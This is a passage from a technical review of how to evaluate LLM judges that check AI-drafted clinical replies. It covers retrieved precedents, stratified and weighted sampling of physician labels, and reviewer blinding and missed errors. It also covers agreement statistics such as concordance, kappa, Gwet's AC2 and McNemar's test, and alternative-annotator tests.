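Grading schoolwork is a natural use for retrieved examples because teachers often have graded answers to the same question. The judge in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) takes its examples from these answers, either at random or by embedding distance. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) describes a grader that retrieves three graded answers, from the same question if students have answered it before and otherwise from all questions. Its designers chose this method because Fateen and colleagues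 had found in 2024 that selecting examples for each student's answer significantly improved grading.

Results are less promising for longer texts. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLM graders that were shown the most similar past essays. Showing the graders more of them didn't improve agreement with the human grades, perhaps because two essays on the same theme can deserve very different marks.

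A judge can also learn from stored human feedback without putting past cases in its final prompt. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) retrieves records of questions and answers that reveal weaknesses in the grading rubric, then uses them to rewrite the rubric. Retrieving similar records led to better grading than retrieving random ones on four of six questions, but if similarity made no difference, a result at least that good would occur by chance about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that the most similar records aren't always the most informative, and they trained a program to choose records by how much the records improve the rubric.

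This approach has a practical advantage for a clinic because physicians who correct the guardrail can read and approve the revised rule, such as "don't flag a missing phone number". The effect of three retrieved corrections is harder to predict.

### Background knowledge as a contrast

Some judges retrieve facts instead of past cases. *Retrieval-Augmented Relevance Judgment for Specialized Domains* (Motegi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could judge a document's relevance to a search query more accurately when given background information. The method, RAJ, searches the web for the query, has a model condense the results into a short definition, and gives the judge that definition. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, accuracy against human labels rose from 61.6% to 70.6% for industrial parts but hardly changed for news, presumably because the judge could already assess news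 without the definitions.

The RAJ study's controls are a good model for studies of past cases. On three of the datasets, not including industrial parts, GPT-4-turbo averaged 74.4% with no definition and 73.7% with a definition of a different query. It averaged 75.6% with RAJ's definition, and the same when a model wrote the definition from memory without searching. Search added nothing on average in that comparison because a loss on news cancelled out small gains on the two medical datasets. Giving the judge the full text of a web page lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

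*Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also retrieves knowledge, here to grade science answers. Retrieval improved agreement with experts in most comparisons, but kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, still ranged only from 0 to 0.331.

### Comparing the results

| Task and source | Cases shown | Compared with | Gain or loss | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
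| Errors in AI-drafted replies (Chen and colleagues) | Similar precedents | No past cases | +17 points in concordance on error codes | 100 messages |
| Errors in translations (Finkelstein and colleagues) | Rated translations of the same sentence | Rated translations of assorted sentences | +16.9 points in F1 on 2023 data, +11.1 on 2024 data | 12 to 17 systems per language pair; about 180 sentences for Chinese–English |
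| Choosing the better answer (Wu and colleagues) | Similar questions with people's choices | Random examples | +8.7 points in accuracy for gpt-5.1, +39.3 for gpt-4o-mini | 50 cases |
| Errors in clinical notes (Ahmed and colleagues) | Similar texts with errors marked | Random examples | GPT-4.1: +1.6 points in accuracy on flags, +3.3 on sentences | 925 texts |
| Safety of AI agents (*AgentAuditor*) | Similar records with verdicts and reasoning | Random examples from the same store | +13.3 points in accuracy | 564 records |
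| Quality of clinical summaries (*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*) | Random scored summaries | No examples | ICC: −0.032 for GPT-4o, +0.015 for o3-mini | 40 summaries |
| Grading students' answers (*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*) | Similar records, used to rewrite the rubric | Random records | Better on 4 of 6 questions | 6 questions |

Similar cases did better than random ones in all five comparisons that tested this, and the SAGE paper also reports gains from similar examples. But the largest gains came from the studies whose designs most favoured a large gain. Finkelstein and colleagues had ratings of the same sentence by the same person, Wu and colleagues used a dataset in which the correct label never changed, and the agent-safety researchers compared settings on their test set. The clinical-note study kept its archive separate from the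 test texts and has the largest test set for which the table gives a full count, and its gain was only a few points. A builder planning a guardrail should probably start from that figure.

The table doesn't show whether stronger models need past cases less. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the stronger model gained less from similar examples. On clinical notes, GPT-5 gained more than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini (2.9 points versus 0.9 on error flags). A small model may have more to learn from examples but be worse at using them.

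Only Chen and colleagues showed the judge precedents without people's verdicts, scores or corrections. The other studies included them, and in the agent-safety tests, reversing the verdicts showed how much the results depended on them. A hospital with an archive of old replies but no rated drafts can't assume it would get the same benefit. It could find out fairly cheaply by having physicians rate a few dozen old drafts, then comparing a judge shown those drafts and ratings with one shown only the clinicians' replies.

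## Choosing and labelling the human sample

Physicians rarely have time to label every draft that a judge has checked, so they label a sample, and the builder uses it to estimate how well the judge performs on all the drafts. The way the builder picks that sample can double the judge's measured sensitivity without any change to the judge.

### Random, stratified and enriched samples

In a simple random sample, every draft has the same chance of selection. RAEC's baseline judge flagged 350 of 1,570 drafts, or 22.3%, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 22 flagged drafts. A clinic could calculate every measure directly from those 100 drafts, but its precision estimate would depend on only the 22 or so that were flagged.

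To take a stratified sample, the builder sorts the drafts into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Drawing 22 flagged and 78 unflagged drafts would match the proportions in the full set, so the measures would still need no correction.

An enriched sample over-represents one group, as Chen and colleagues' sample did with flagged messages. This uses a physician's time sensibly, because when half of the sample is flagged drafts, the physician checks more than twice as many flags as in a random sample. But enrichment distorts some of the measures.

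### Weighting the sample back to the full set

Suppose the baseline judge's flags defined the two groups, and the physician found an error in 35 of the 50 flagged drafts and 22 of the 50 unflagged ones. These counts are invented, but they add up to the 57 messages in which RAEC's physician found an error. Each flagged draft in the sample represents 350 / 50 = 7 drafts in the full set, and each unflagged draft represents 1,220 / 50 = 24.4.

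| | Drafts in the sample | Weight | Estimate for all 1,570 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error | 35 | 7 | 245 |
| Flagged, sound | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Unflagged, with an error | 22 | 24.4 | 537 |
| Unflagged, sound | 28 | 24.4 | 683 |

The judge's sensitivity is 61% (35 of 57) in the sample but 31% (245 of 782) in the full set. The sample overstates sensitivity because it leaves out most of the unflagged drafts, which contain the missed errors. It understates specificity, which is 65% in the sample and 87% in the full set. Precision stays at 70% because it uses only flagged drafts, and the false omission rate stays at 44% because it uses only unflagged ones.

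The general formula, for any number of groups, is:

sensitivity = sum of (W × share of the group with both an error and a flag) / sum of (W × share of the group with an error)

W is the group's share of the full set. The builder has to sum the numerator and denominator separately across the groups before dividing. Averaging the groups' sensitivities instead would be meaningless, because the judge's sensitivity is 100% among flagged drafts and 0% among unflagged ones by definition. The weighted average would be 22.3%, which is just the share of drafts the judge flags.

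Enrichment causes more trouble when a builder compares two judges on a sample drawn using only one judge's flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second judge reads the same 100 drafts. It flags 30 of the 50 drafts that the baseline flagged, 25 of them correctly. It also flags 6 of the 50 that the baseline passed, 3 of them correctly.

| | In the sample | Weighted to all 1,570 |
|---|---|---|
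| Baseline judge's sensitivity | 61% | 31% |
| Second judge's sensitivity | 49% | 32% |
| Baseline judge's precision | 70% | 70% |
| Second judge's precision | 78% | 70% |

In the sample, the second judge seems more precise but less sensitive than the first. In the full set, the two judges are almost equally good on both measures.

This correction can't be exact for RAEC. Chen and colleagues say they sampled messages by whether the "automated LLM guardrail" had found an error, but they don't say whether this was the baseline judge or the judge with precedents. If either one alone had defined the groups, it should have flagged 50 of the 100 messages, but the baseline flagged 43 and the judge with precedents flagged 36. Perhaps a flag from either version counted, or perhaps the researchers reran the judge after drawing the sample and got slightly different answers.

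A rough correction is still possible. Precedents raised exact agreement with the physician by 17 messages out of 100. Assuming the baseline's flags did define the groups, the gain across the full set would be about 8 percentage points if all 17 were flagged messages, and about 26 points if all 17 were unflagged. The true gain is probably closer to 8 points, because an unflagged message can add to it only if the judge with precedents newly flags the message and chooses exactly the right codes, and that judge flagged fewer messages overall.

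Weighting also makes some estimates unstable. Suppose a much better judge leaves an error in only 1 of the 50 unflagged drafts, with 35 errors among the flagged ones as before. Its weighted sensitivity is 91%, but that would drop to 83% if the physician found one more error among the unflagged drafts and rise to 100% if the physician found none. As judges improve, someone has to read more unflagged drafts to measure what they miss.

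### Using models to choose the cases

Other information might make better groups than flags do. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, using LLMs that judged how relevant a document was to a search query. They wanted groups that separated each LLM's right answers from its wrong ones, because a sample gives a more precise estimate when the cases within each group are alike. They tried the LLM's label, the probability it gave that label, and several other signs of confidence. The label predicted mistakes best for all three LLMs on all three document collections, and adding the other signals helped only a little.

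They then simulated drawing cases one at a time until the margin of error fell to 0.05. In the best case, stratified sampling needed 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling, which suggests that a guardrail builder can get much of the benefit from the flags alone. Merlo and colleagues also warn that formulas for simple random samples can give biased estimates and invalid margins of error when the sample is stratified.

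Other methods select individual cases. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to choose texts for estimating how well a judge's scores agree with people's, as measured by the ICC. They report estimates up to 41% more precise than with random selection. The best method grouped similar texts into clusters and sampled from those. On their poster, they put its benefit at up to 31% when there are few labels.

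*Metric Match* (2026) describes a method that uses other LLMs as stand-ins for people:

1. Several LLMs score every text, and the program calculates how well the judge agrees with them across the whole set.
2. The program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
3. It picks the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other LLMs is closest to the figure for the whole set, and people label that one.

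The researchers tested this method on four collections of human ratings, including one of medical texts. The average error in the estimated agreement was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels on average. For the medical texts, they calculate that cutting the sample from 50 to 25 would save $1,041.67, at $500 an hour and five minutes per label.

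These are averages, and a clinic that draws its sample only once might notice little benefit. In individual trials, the chosen subset beat a random one only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels it did so about half the time. The method also targets correlations between scores, while a clinic needs to know how many errors the judge misses. If every LLM overlooks a missing swelling warning, their scores agree and the program has no basis for selecting such drafts. For a guardrail, drawing randomly from flagged and unflagged drafts is simpler, and the sampling weights are known.

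### Who labels, and what they can see

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study by a Mayo Clinic team, physicians labelled all 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant, rather than a sample. They judged 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect, and the LLM judge caught 322 of those (90.2%). This rate needs no weighting, because the physicians labelled every exchange regardless of the judge's verdict.

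Two physicians from a pool of three labelled each exchange without seeing each other's answers. They discussed any disagreements, and the third physician joined when necessary. The team also published the original labels. The judge ran afterwards, so its verdicts couldn't have influenced the physicians.

The average patient contributed more than 11 exchanges, which probably resemble one another, so the study's 1,285 exchanges contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones would. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for this. The judge and the assistant both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a judge using another company's model might have done better or worse.

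Chen and colleagues call their physician's review independent, but they don't say whether the physician could see the judge's flags. A reviewer who can see the flags may look for the errors they describe, or may skim drafts that weren't flagged. Either would bring the reference labels closer to the judge's.

Reviewers who label drafts for a test of retrieval shouldn't see the past cases shown to the judge. If a physician reads five old replies that mention swelling and then marks a draft down for leaving it out, the label will favour the judge that was shown the same replies.

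### Errors that reviewers miss

Careful blinding doesn't help if the reviewers overlook errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how often this happens with chatbot answers to medical questions. They collected 541 answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into short sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that made a factual claim and had at least two reviewers. The reviewers disagreed about 402 of these and agreed on the other 1,339, of which they marked only 6 as containing an error.

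A GPT-5 judge then looked for errors that the reviewers had missed. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 doubtful sections to two new groups, general practitioners and professional fact-checkers. The first reviewers had disagreed with each other or with the judge about nearly all of these sections. The practitioners found an error in 692 of them, and the fact-checkers in 596.

By the practitioners' verdicts, a single first reviewer had found only 21% of the errors, while the judge had found 71%. Many of the missed errors were important. The practitioners reported a major error in 35% of the assessments they made before seeing anyone's comments.

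The judge's measured precision depended almost entirely on the reference labels. Only 2% of its flags were correct on the sections where the first reviewers agreed, but 90% were correct when the practitioners' verdicts were included. The second figure also covers sections on which the first reviewers had disagreed. Even so, a builder who saw only the first figure would have discarded a useful judge.

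Some of the gap arises because the two groups defined errors differently. The first reviewers were told not to check citations, and missing information didn't count as an error in their section labels. The practitioners sometimes counted citation problems and missing information as errors. Omissions are among the most important errors for a guardrail to catch. If the reviewers' instructions exclude them, the judge's correct flags for omissions will count as false alarms.

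Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, an existing collection of expert-labelled chatbot answers. Practitioners confirmed 78% of the extra errors the judge reported there. Some concerned matters that MedExpert's creators may not have meant to cover, such as whether an answer put a cheese in the right category for pregnant women. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

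#### How a correct flag becomes a false alarm

Incomplete labels reward judges that overlook the same errors as the reviewer. If a draft about lisinopril lacks the swelling warning and the physician doesn't notice, the draft is labelled sound. A judge that flags the omission is then charged with a false positive, while one that misses it is scored as correct.

In the invented example from the start, clinicians found an error in 40 of 200 drafts, and the judge flagged 50 drafts, including 30 of those 40. To see the size of the effect, suppose that 15 of the judge's 20 "false alarms" were real errors, and that another 5 errors are in drafts that neither the clinicians nor the judge flagged.

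| Reference labels | Precision | Sensitivity | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | 60% | 75% | 6.7% |
| Disagreements reviewed again | 90% | 82% | 6.7% |
| All drafts reviewed again | 90% | 75% | 10% |

Reviewing only the disagreements corrects the precision estimate but makes the sensitivity estimate too high, because nobody rechecks the drafts that everyone passed. Cecil and Freedman's figures have this weakness. They did send for review 35 sections where they had prompted a chatbot to insert an error and nobody had found one, but this did not reveal naturally occurring errors that everyone had missed.

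This kind of second review also favours the judge whose flags were reviewed. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again with the same instructions, its typical precision against the practitioners' labels fell from 90% to 82%, and its sensitivity fell from 71% to 67%. Some of the new flags were on sections that nobody had reviewed a second time, so they counted as wrong even if they were correct. A clinic that compares two judges should therefore send both judges' flags for a second review.

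Some of the codes that RAEC's judge reported but the physician didn't may also have been real errors. If so, both versions of the judge were more precise than they appeared. But Cecil and Freedman studied factual errors, and reviewers who re-examined the judge's extra reports of "Lack of Empathy" might confirm a much smaller share of them.

#### Persuasion and real disagreement

A second review can also introduce wrong labels. Cecil and Freedman's practitioners first assessed a section alone, then read the comments from the earlier reviewers and the judge and could revise their verdict. They reported an error in 65% of their assessments before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. The comments may have pointed out real errors, or they may have persuaded the practitioners of errors that weren't there, a risk Cecil and Freedman acknowledge. Recording both verdicts, as they did, at least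 shows how many labels depend on the comments.

Experts also disagree with each other. When two practitioners assessed the same section, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time. Even the 81% overstates how consistent the practitioners were, because they found errors in most sections and would often have agreed by chance.

Cecil and Freedman scored the judge only on sections where adjudicators agreed. This avoids disputed reference labels, but it removes some of the hardest cases and could make a judge look better than it is. A clinic could score the judge with and without the disputed drafts, and could ask each physician to relabel a few drafts some weeks later. If physicians often contradict their own earlier labels, the cause is probably carelessness or vague definitions. If they are consistent but still disagree with one another, the clinic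 has to decide whose standard the guardrail should follow.

Reviewers can also miss errors when they judge a draft as a whole. Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers rated some longer answers fully accurate overall, but most of those answers contained at least one faulty section. Reviewers should therefore check each sentence of a draft before giving an overall verdict.

### Separate cases for tuning and testing

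Builders usually improve a judge by studying its mistakes and changing the instructions. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) shows how checking the change on those same mistakes can go wrong. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether listings from two online shops described the same product. It got 67 pairs wrong that a simple word-matching program got right, often because it gave too little weight to matching model numbers. Shrestha added two worked examples and an instruction to give these numbers priority.

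Shrestha tested the new prompt on the 67 pairs and 50 controls. It corrected 28 of the 67 mistakes and introduced an error in only 1 control. But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914, and recall fell from 90.2% to 84.6%. Shrestha concludes that the model had come to rely too heavily on model numbers.

The small test was extremely enriched for pairs that the old prompt had got wrong, so its results needed weighting. The old prompt had been right on 2,086 pairs. If the 50 controls were a fair sample of these, each stood for about 42 pairs. The one control that the new prompt got wrong therefore implied about 42 new mistakes, more than the 28 that the prompt fixed. An estimate based on a single control is very rough, but it was enough to show that the test couldn't establish an improvement.

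The Mayo Clinic team used separate cases to refine the judge and to test it. Physicians wrote 132 simulated patient questions, including difficult borderline cases, and the team used the assistant's answers to refine the judge's instructions. It then tested the judge on the 1,285 real exchanges without changing the instructions. Simulated questions may be tidier than real ones, so a clinic with enough old messages might prefer to use those for refining the judge. In either case, a builder who changes the judge after seeing the test results needs new test cases.

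### A short protocol

For a clinic that wants to know whether precedents improve its judge, these steps would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Divide the messages into a tuning set and a test set, with all of a patient's messages in the same set. Keep the test messages out of the archive.
2. Adjust the instructions and the search on the tuning set only. Then fix both versions of the judge and run them on the whole test set.
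3. Sort the test drafts into four groups: those that both versions flagged, those that only the baseline flagged, those that only the version with precedents flagged, and those that neither flagged. Draw at random from each group, and record its size. Take extra drafts from the two groups where the versions differ, but enough from the last group to estimate what both versions miss.
4. Have two clinicians label each draft separately. Give them the patient's record and the list of errors, including omissions, but hide the flags, the precedents and each other's labels.
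5. Give a third clinician every draft on which the clinicians or either version of the judge disagreed, mixed with a random tenth of the remaining drafts. Don't reveal who reported which error. Each new error in the random tenth counts ten times, because it stands for others that nobody rechecked.
6. Weight each draft by the size of its group divided by the number drawn from it. Publish the counts for each group alongside the weighted results, so that others can check the calculation.

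## Measuring agreement and testing the difference

Once a physician has labelled the sample, the builder has two lists of errors for each draft, the physician's and the judge's. Several measures can summarise how well the lists agree, and the choice of measure can change which judge looks better. RAEC is a good example because Chen and colleagues published detailed counts for their 100 labelled messages. Figures marked "calculated" are not in their paper but follow from those counts by arithmetic.

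### Concordance and the judge that never flags

Concordance, the main measure in the RAEC study, counts a message as a match only if the judge's set of labels is identical to the physician's. This makes it strict for drafts with errors but lenient for drafts that neither the judge nor the physician labels, because two empty sets are identical.

The physician found no error in 43 of the 100 messages. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore match the physician on those 43, whether the labels were codes, subdomains or domains.

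| Concordance with the physician | Codes | Subdomains | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that never flags (calculated) | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Baseline judge | 33% | 35% | 45% |
| Judge with precedents | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Adding precedents raised the judge's score on codes from 33%, which is 10 points below a program that always returns an empty list, to 50%, which is 7 points above it. More than half of the improvement therefore only brought the judge level with that program.

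The baseline judge had some value, since it found 30 of the physician's 102 codes and the empty list finds none. But under concordance, a flag counts as a match only when every code is right, which is hard with 59 codes to choose from. Flagging a sound draft always loses a match. Tuning a judge to maximise concordance would probably produce one that rarely flags anything, which is bad in a guardrail.

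### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC2

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they both choose the same label most of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC2 both try to remove this luck:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. For a yes-or-no label, suppose the judge flags a share *j* of the drafts and the physician a share *p*, and let *m* be the average of *j* and *p*:

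chance agreement in kappa = j × p + (1 − j) × (1 − p)

chance agreement in AC2 = 2 × m × (1 − m)

(On a rating scale, AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses. With only two labels there are no near misses, and AC2 reduces to an older measure called AC1.)

Here are three invented sets of 100 drafts. Errors are rare in the first and third and common in the second.

| | Rare errors | Common errors | Rare errors, judge never flags |
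|---|---|---|---|
| Both report an error | 2 | 46 | 0 |
| Only the judge does | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the physician does | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither does | 90 | 46 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

In the first set, the judge and the physician each flag 6% of the drafts, and they agree on 92%. If both flagged 6% at random, they would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. Kappa uses this figure as chance agreement, and because 92% is only slightly higher, kappa is low. AC2 is based on the assumption that when most drafts are sound, most cases are easy and leave little room for guessing. Its chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.3%, so the same 92% gives a high score. When errors are common enough that each flags half the drafts, chance agreement is 50% under both measures and the scores are the same.

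Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 for skewed ratings. They compared LLM judges with human raters on legal search results and answers at Bloomberg Law, using a scale of 1 to 4. For GPT-4o, the best of their six judges, exact agreement was 56%, kappa was 0.35, and AC2 was 0.78 under the more generous of two partial-credit schemes. Part of the gap between kappa and AC2 is unrelated to skew, because their kappa gave no credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, does give such credit and was 0.70.

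The choice of measure also changed how the weaker judges ranked. Claude 3 Opus matched the human rating exactly 40% of the time and Llama 2 70B 26%, but Llama's ordering of items was closer to people's (a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.64). A developer ranking search results might prefer Llama, while one who needs the right score for each answer would prefer Claude. Pradhan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a judge by a single measure.

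AC2 is a poor choice for a guardrail, though. In the table above, the judge that never flags an error has a kappa of 0, but its AC2 is higher than that of the judge that catches two of the six errors. A low kappa, however, may reflect rare errors more than a bad judge, and kappas from two clinics with different error rates aren't comparable. Either statistic should be reported with the four counts, so that readers can work out how many errors the judge missed.

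### Messages gained and lost

McNemar's test uses only the messages on which the two judges' results differ. A message counts as gained if precedents turned a mismatch into a match, and as lost if they turned a match into a mismatch. If precedents made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely.

In its common form, the test calculates

(|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost)

and a result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious because messages come in whole numbers.

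Chen and colleagues published the p-values without the numbers of messages gained and lost, but readers can calculate those numbers. Gains minus losses must equal the rise in concordance, which is 17 messages for codes, and only one pair of numbers with that difference gives the published p-value. The same method works for the other two levels.

| Level | Gained (calculated) | Lost (calculated) | Published p-value | Rise in concordance, with 95% interval (calculated) |
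|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 18 | 1 | 0.0002 | 17 points (9 to 25) |
| Subdomains | 16 | 1 | 0.0007 | 15 points (7 to 23) |
| Domains | 17 | 6 | 0.037 | 11 points (2 to 20) |

This assumes the researchers used the continuity correction. They probably did, because neither the uncorrected test nor the exact version can reproduce all three p-values.

The interval comes from the same counts, where *n* is the number of messages:

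rise ± 1.96 × √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

For codes, the square root is √(19 − 289/100) = 4.01, so the margin is 1.96 × 4.01 / 100, or about 8 points. Treating the two runs as using different messages would give much wider intervals, from about 4 to 30 points for codes and from −3 to 25 for domains. The domain result would then no longer be significant. Running both judges on the same drafts therefore makes the comparison much more precise, and it takes no extra physician time.

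The intervals are more informative than the p-values. For codes, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be anywhere from 9 to 25 points. For domains, it could be as small as 2 points, which might not justify building an archive.

Precedents spoiled only one exact match on codes but six matches on domains. In at least five of those six messages, the baseline judge had the right domains but the wrong codes, so its score on codes was already zero and could not fall any further.

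The intervals account only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for the choice of physician. They also assume the same share of flagged drafts as in this enriched sample.

### Finding the right label and finding the bad message

A guardrail must first flag the messages a person should review, and the error code each one gets matters only after that. The error codes can improve a lot while the set of flagged messages hardly changes.

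The judge with precedents missed at least 21 faulty messages among the 64 it left unflagged, compared with at least 14 of 57 for the baseline judge. Based on the flag counts alone, precedents might seem to have made RAEC worse at this decision.

The concordance figures give a better estimate for the baseline judge. A message that neither the judge nor the physician marks counts as a match on codes. The baseline judge had only 33 code matches in total, so at most 33 of its 57 unflagged messages can have been error-free. It must therefore have missed at least 24 messages with errors, not 14.

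The number of missed domain labels also limits how many faulty messages each judge could have passed, because a judge that passes a faulty message misses at least one domain that the physician marked. The baseline judge missed 31 labels and the judge with precedents missed 26, so they passed at most 31 and 26 faulty messages, respectively.

Together, these limits allow a rough reconstruction of how well each judge separated faulty messages from sound ones:

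| Calculated from the published counts | Baseline judge | Judge with precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty messages missed, of 57 | 24 to 31 | 21 to 26 |
| Sound messages flagged, of 43 | 10 to 17 | 0 to 5 |
| Flagged messages that had an error | 60% to 77% | 86% to 100% |
| Unflagged messages that had an error | 42% to 54% | 33% to 41% |
| Cohen's kappa for flagged or not | 0.06 to 0.33 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

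These ranges aren't confidence intervals. They show what is possible for these 100 messages, given what the researchers published.

The clearest effect of precedents was to reduce false alarms. The baseline judge flagged at least 10 sound messages, and the judge with precedents flagged at most 5. Similar examples also reduced GPT-4.1's false alarms when Ahmed and colleagues tested it on clinical notes. The effect on missed faulty messages is less certain. The judge with precedents may have caught 10 more faulty messages than the baseline or 2 fewer. Either way, the change is much smaller than the near-doubling of sensitivity for codes suggests.

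Precedents therefore seem to have improved the decision to flag as well as the choice of code, which isn't obvious from the flag counts. But about a third or more of the messages the judge passed still contained an error by the physician's standard. That share would be different in an unenriched sample, but there is no evidence here that the clinic could stop reading unflagged drafts.

#### Why a negative predictive value of 98.8% is misleading

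For the judge with precedents, the calculated share of unflagged messages that contained an error is between 33% and 41%. Chen and colleagues report a negative predictive value (1 minus the false omission rate) of 0.988 for this judge, which would put that share at about 1% if it applied to messages.

The difference arises because the researchers counted every possible code on every message as a separate decision. Suppose a draft about lisinopril has one error, a missing warning, and the judge passes it. With 36 possible codes, this counts as one mistake and 35 correct decisions, such as not reporting a wrong name in the greeting. Most of the codes would never have applied to this draft, so leaving them out takes almost no skill.

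On this basis, a judge that never flagged anything would have a negative predictive value and an accuracy of 97.2% (both calculated). The published accuracy of both real judges is lower, at 95.3% for the baseline and 96.7% with precedents.

The totals also have a small inconsistency. The four counts for codes add up to 3,700 for the baseline judge and 3,600 for the judge with precedents. That implies 37 possible codes per message in one case and 36 in the other, although the final list has 59. Perhaps the researchers counted only codes that the judge or the physician had used at least once. Sensitivity, precision and F1 don't depend on these totals, so the main results aren't affected. But counting all 59 codes would raise the negative predictive value with precedents to 99.3% (calculated), even though the judge would find no more errors.

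#### What the matches consisted of

By the same limits, 38 to 43 of the 50 matches between the physician and the judge with precedents were on messages that neither had marked. That judge reproduced the physician's exact codes on only 7 to 12 of the 57 faulty messages. The baseline judge did so on at most 7, and possibly on none.

McNemar's test can also compare the judge that sees precedents to one that never flags a message. The judge with precedents does better on the 7 to 12 faulty messages that it coded perfectly and worse on the 0 to 5 sound messages that it flagged. The net gain is always 7 messages, but the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.15 (calculated). So on concordance, the study's main measure, it isn't certain that the judge with precedents beats one that never flags. It easily beats that judge on sensitivity, which is another reason to treat concordance as a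 secondary measure.

### Comparing the judge with a panel of physicians

It's hard to say whether 50% concordance is good without knowing how often a second physician would have matched the first. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this with a test of whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of the raters does.

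The procedure needs at least three people who have labelled the same cases. It leaves out one of them, say Dr. A, and checks how often the judge and Dr. A each agree with the remaining raters. For example, the judge wins on a draft if it, Dr. B and Dr. C all marked the draft as faulty but Dr. A passed it. If the judge and Dr. A gave the same answer, they tie, which counts as a success for both.

The test then compares two shares:

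judge's share = drafts on which the judge did at least as well as Dr. A / all drafts

Dr. A's share = drafts on which Dr. A did at least as well as the judge / all drafts

The judge beats Dr. A if its share is significantly higher than Dr. A's share minus a margin, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The procedure repeats this test for every rater and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which means at least two of three physicians.

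Suppose that on 100 drafts the judge does better than Dr. A on 10, Dr. A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge's share is 85% and Dr. A's is 90%. The test statistic is the difference in shares minus the margin, divided by its standard error:

(0.05 − 0.2) / 0.05 = −3

This is enough for the judge to win, with a p-value of about 0.002. With a margin of 0.1, the statistic would be −1 and the judge would lose (p = 0.16). So the judge can win against a physician who did better on more drafts. Passing means that the judge is close enough to be worth the saving, and the builder chooses how close that is. In the researchers' experiments, nearly every model passed when the margin was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05.

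The test needs at least 30 cases. A good judge could usually pass with 50 to 100 cases at a margin of 0.2, but usually needed 100 to 150 at a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues also recommend testing each quality separately, because a judge can be good at assessing one and bad at another. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features. A clinic would want separate results for clinical reasoning and communication. With three physicians and five error domains, it would run 15 tests and need to correct for multiple comparisons across all of them.

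Rare errors are a serious problem here too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass by always giving the most common answer, because it ties so often. On one measure of summary quality, experts gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed, apparently because it also usually gave the top score, while the other models gave it to only about 30% of the summaries.

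Their remedy is to weight each case by how rare its label is. If 5 of 100 drafts contain an error, each faulty draft gets a weight of 20 and each sound one about 1.05, so the two groups count equally. But the estimate depends heavily on the five faulty drafts. By their formula for effective sample size, the 100 drafts would count as only about 19 equally weighted ones. A clinic where errors are rare would have to label far more than 100 random drafts, or deliberately include more faulty ones in the sample.

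This test can't be used on RAEC because only one physician labelled the messages. Calderon and colleagues describe a version for that situation. The clinic would keep the physician's labels as the standard and ask several people whose time costs less, perhaps nurses or medical students, to label the same drafts. It would then test whether the judge matches the physician as well as those people do.

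#### Panels without shared raters

Busy physicians may not all be able to label the same 100 drafts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the test that needs at least three human labels per case, but different people can label each case. A clinic could split the work among twelve physicians without having to record who labelled what.

The test measures how well a panel agrees, using Krippendorff's alpha:

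alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works as follows:

1. The program draws a random set of cases, in which some cases can appear more than once, and picks three human labels for each.
2. It calculates alpha for these all-human panels.
3. It replaces one label in each panel with the judge's and calculates alpha again.
4. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement in the mixed panels is no more than a small margin below agreement in the human ones.

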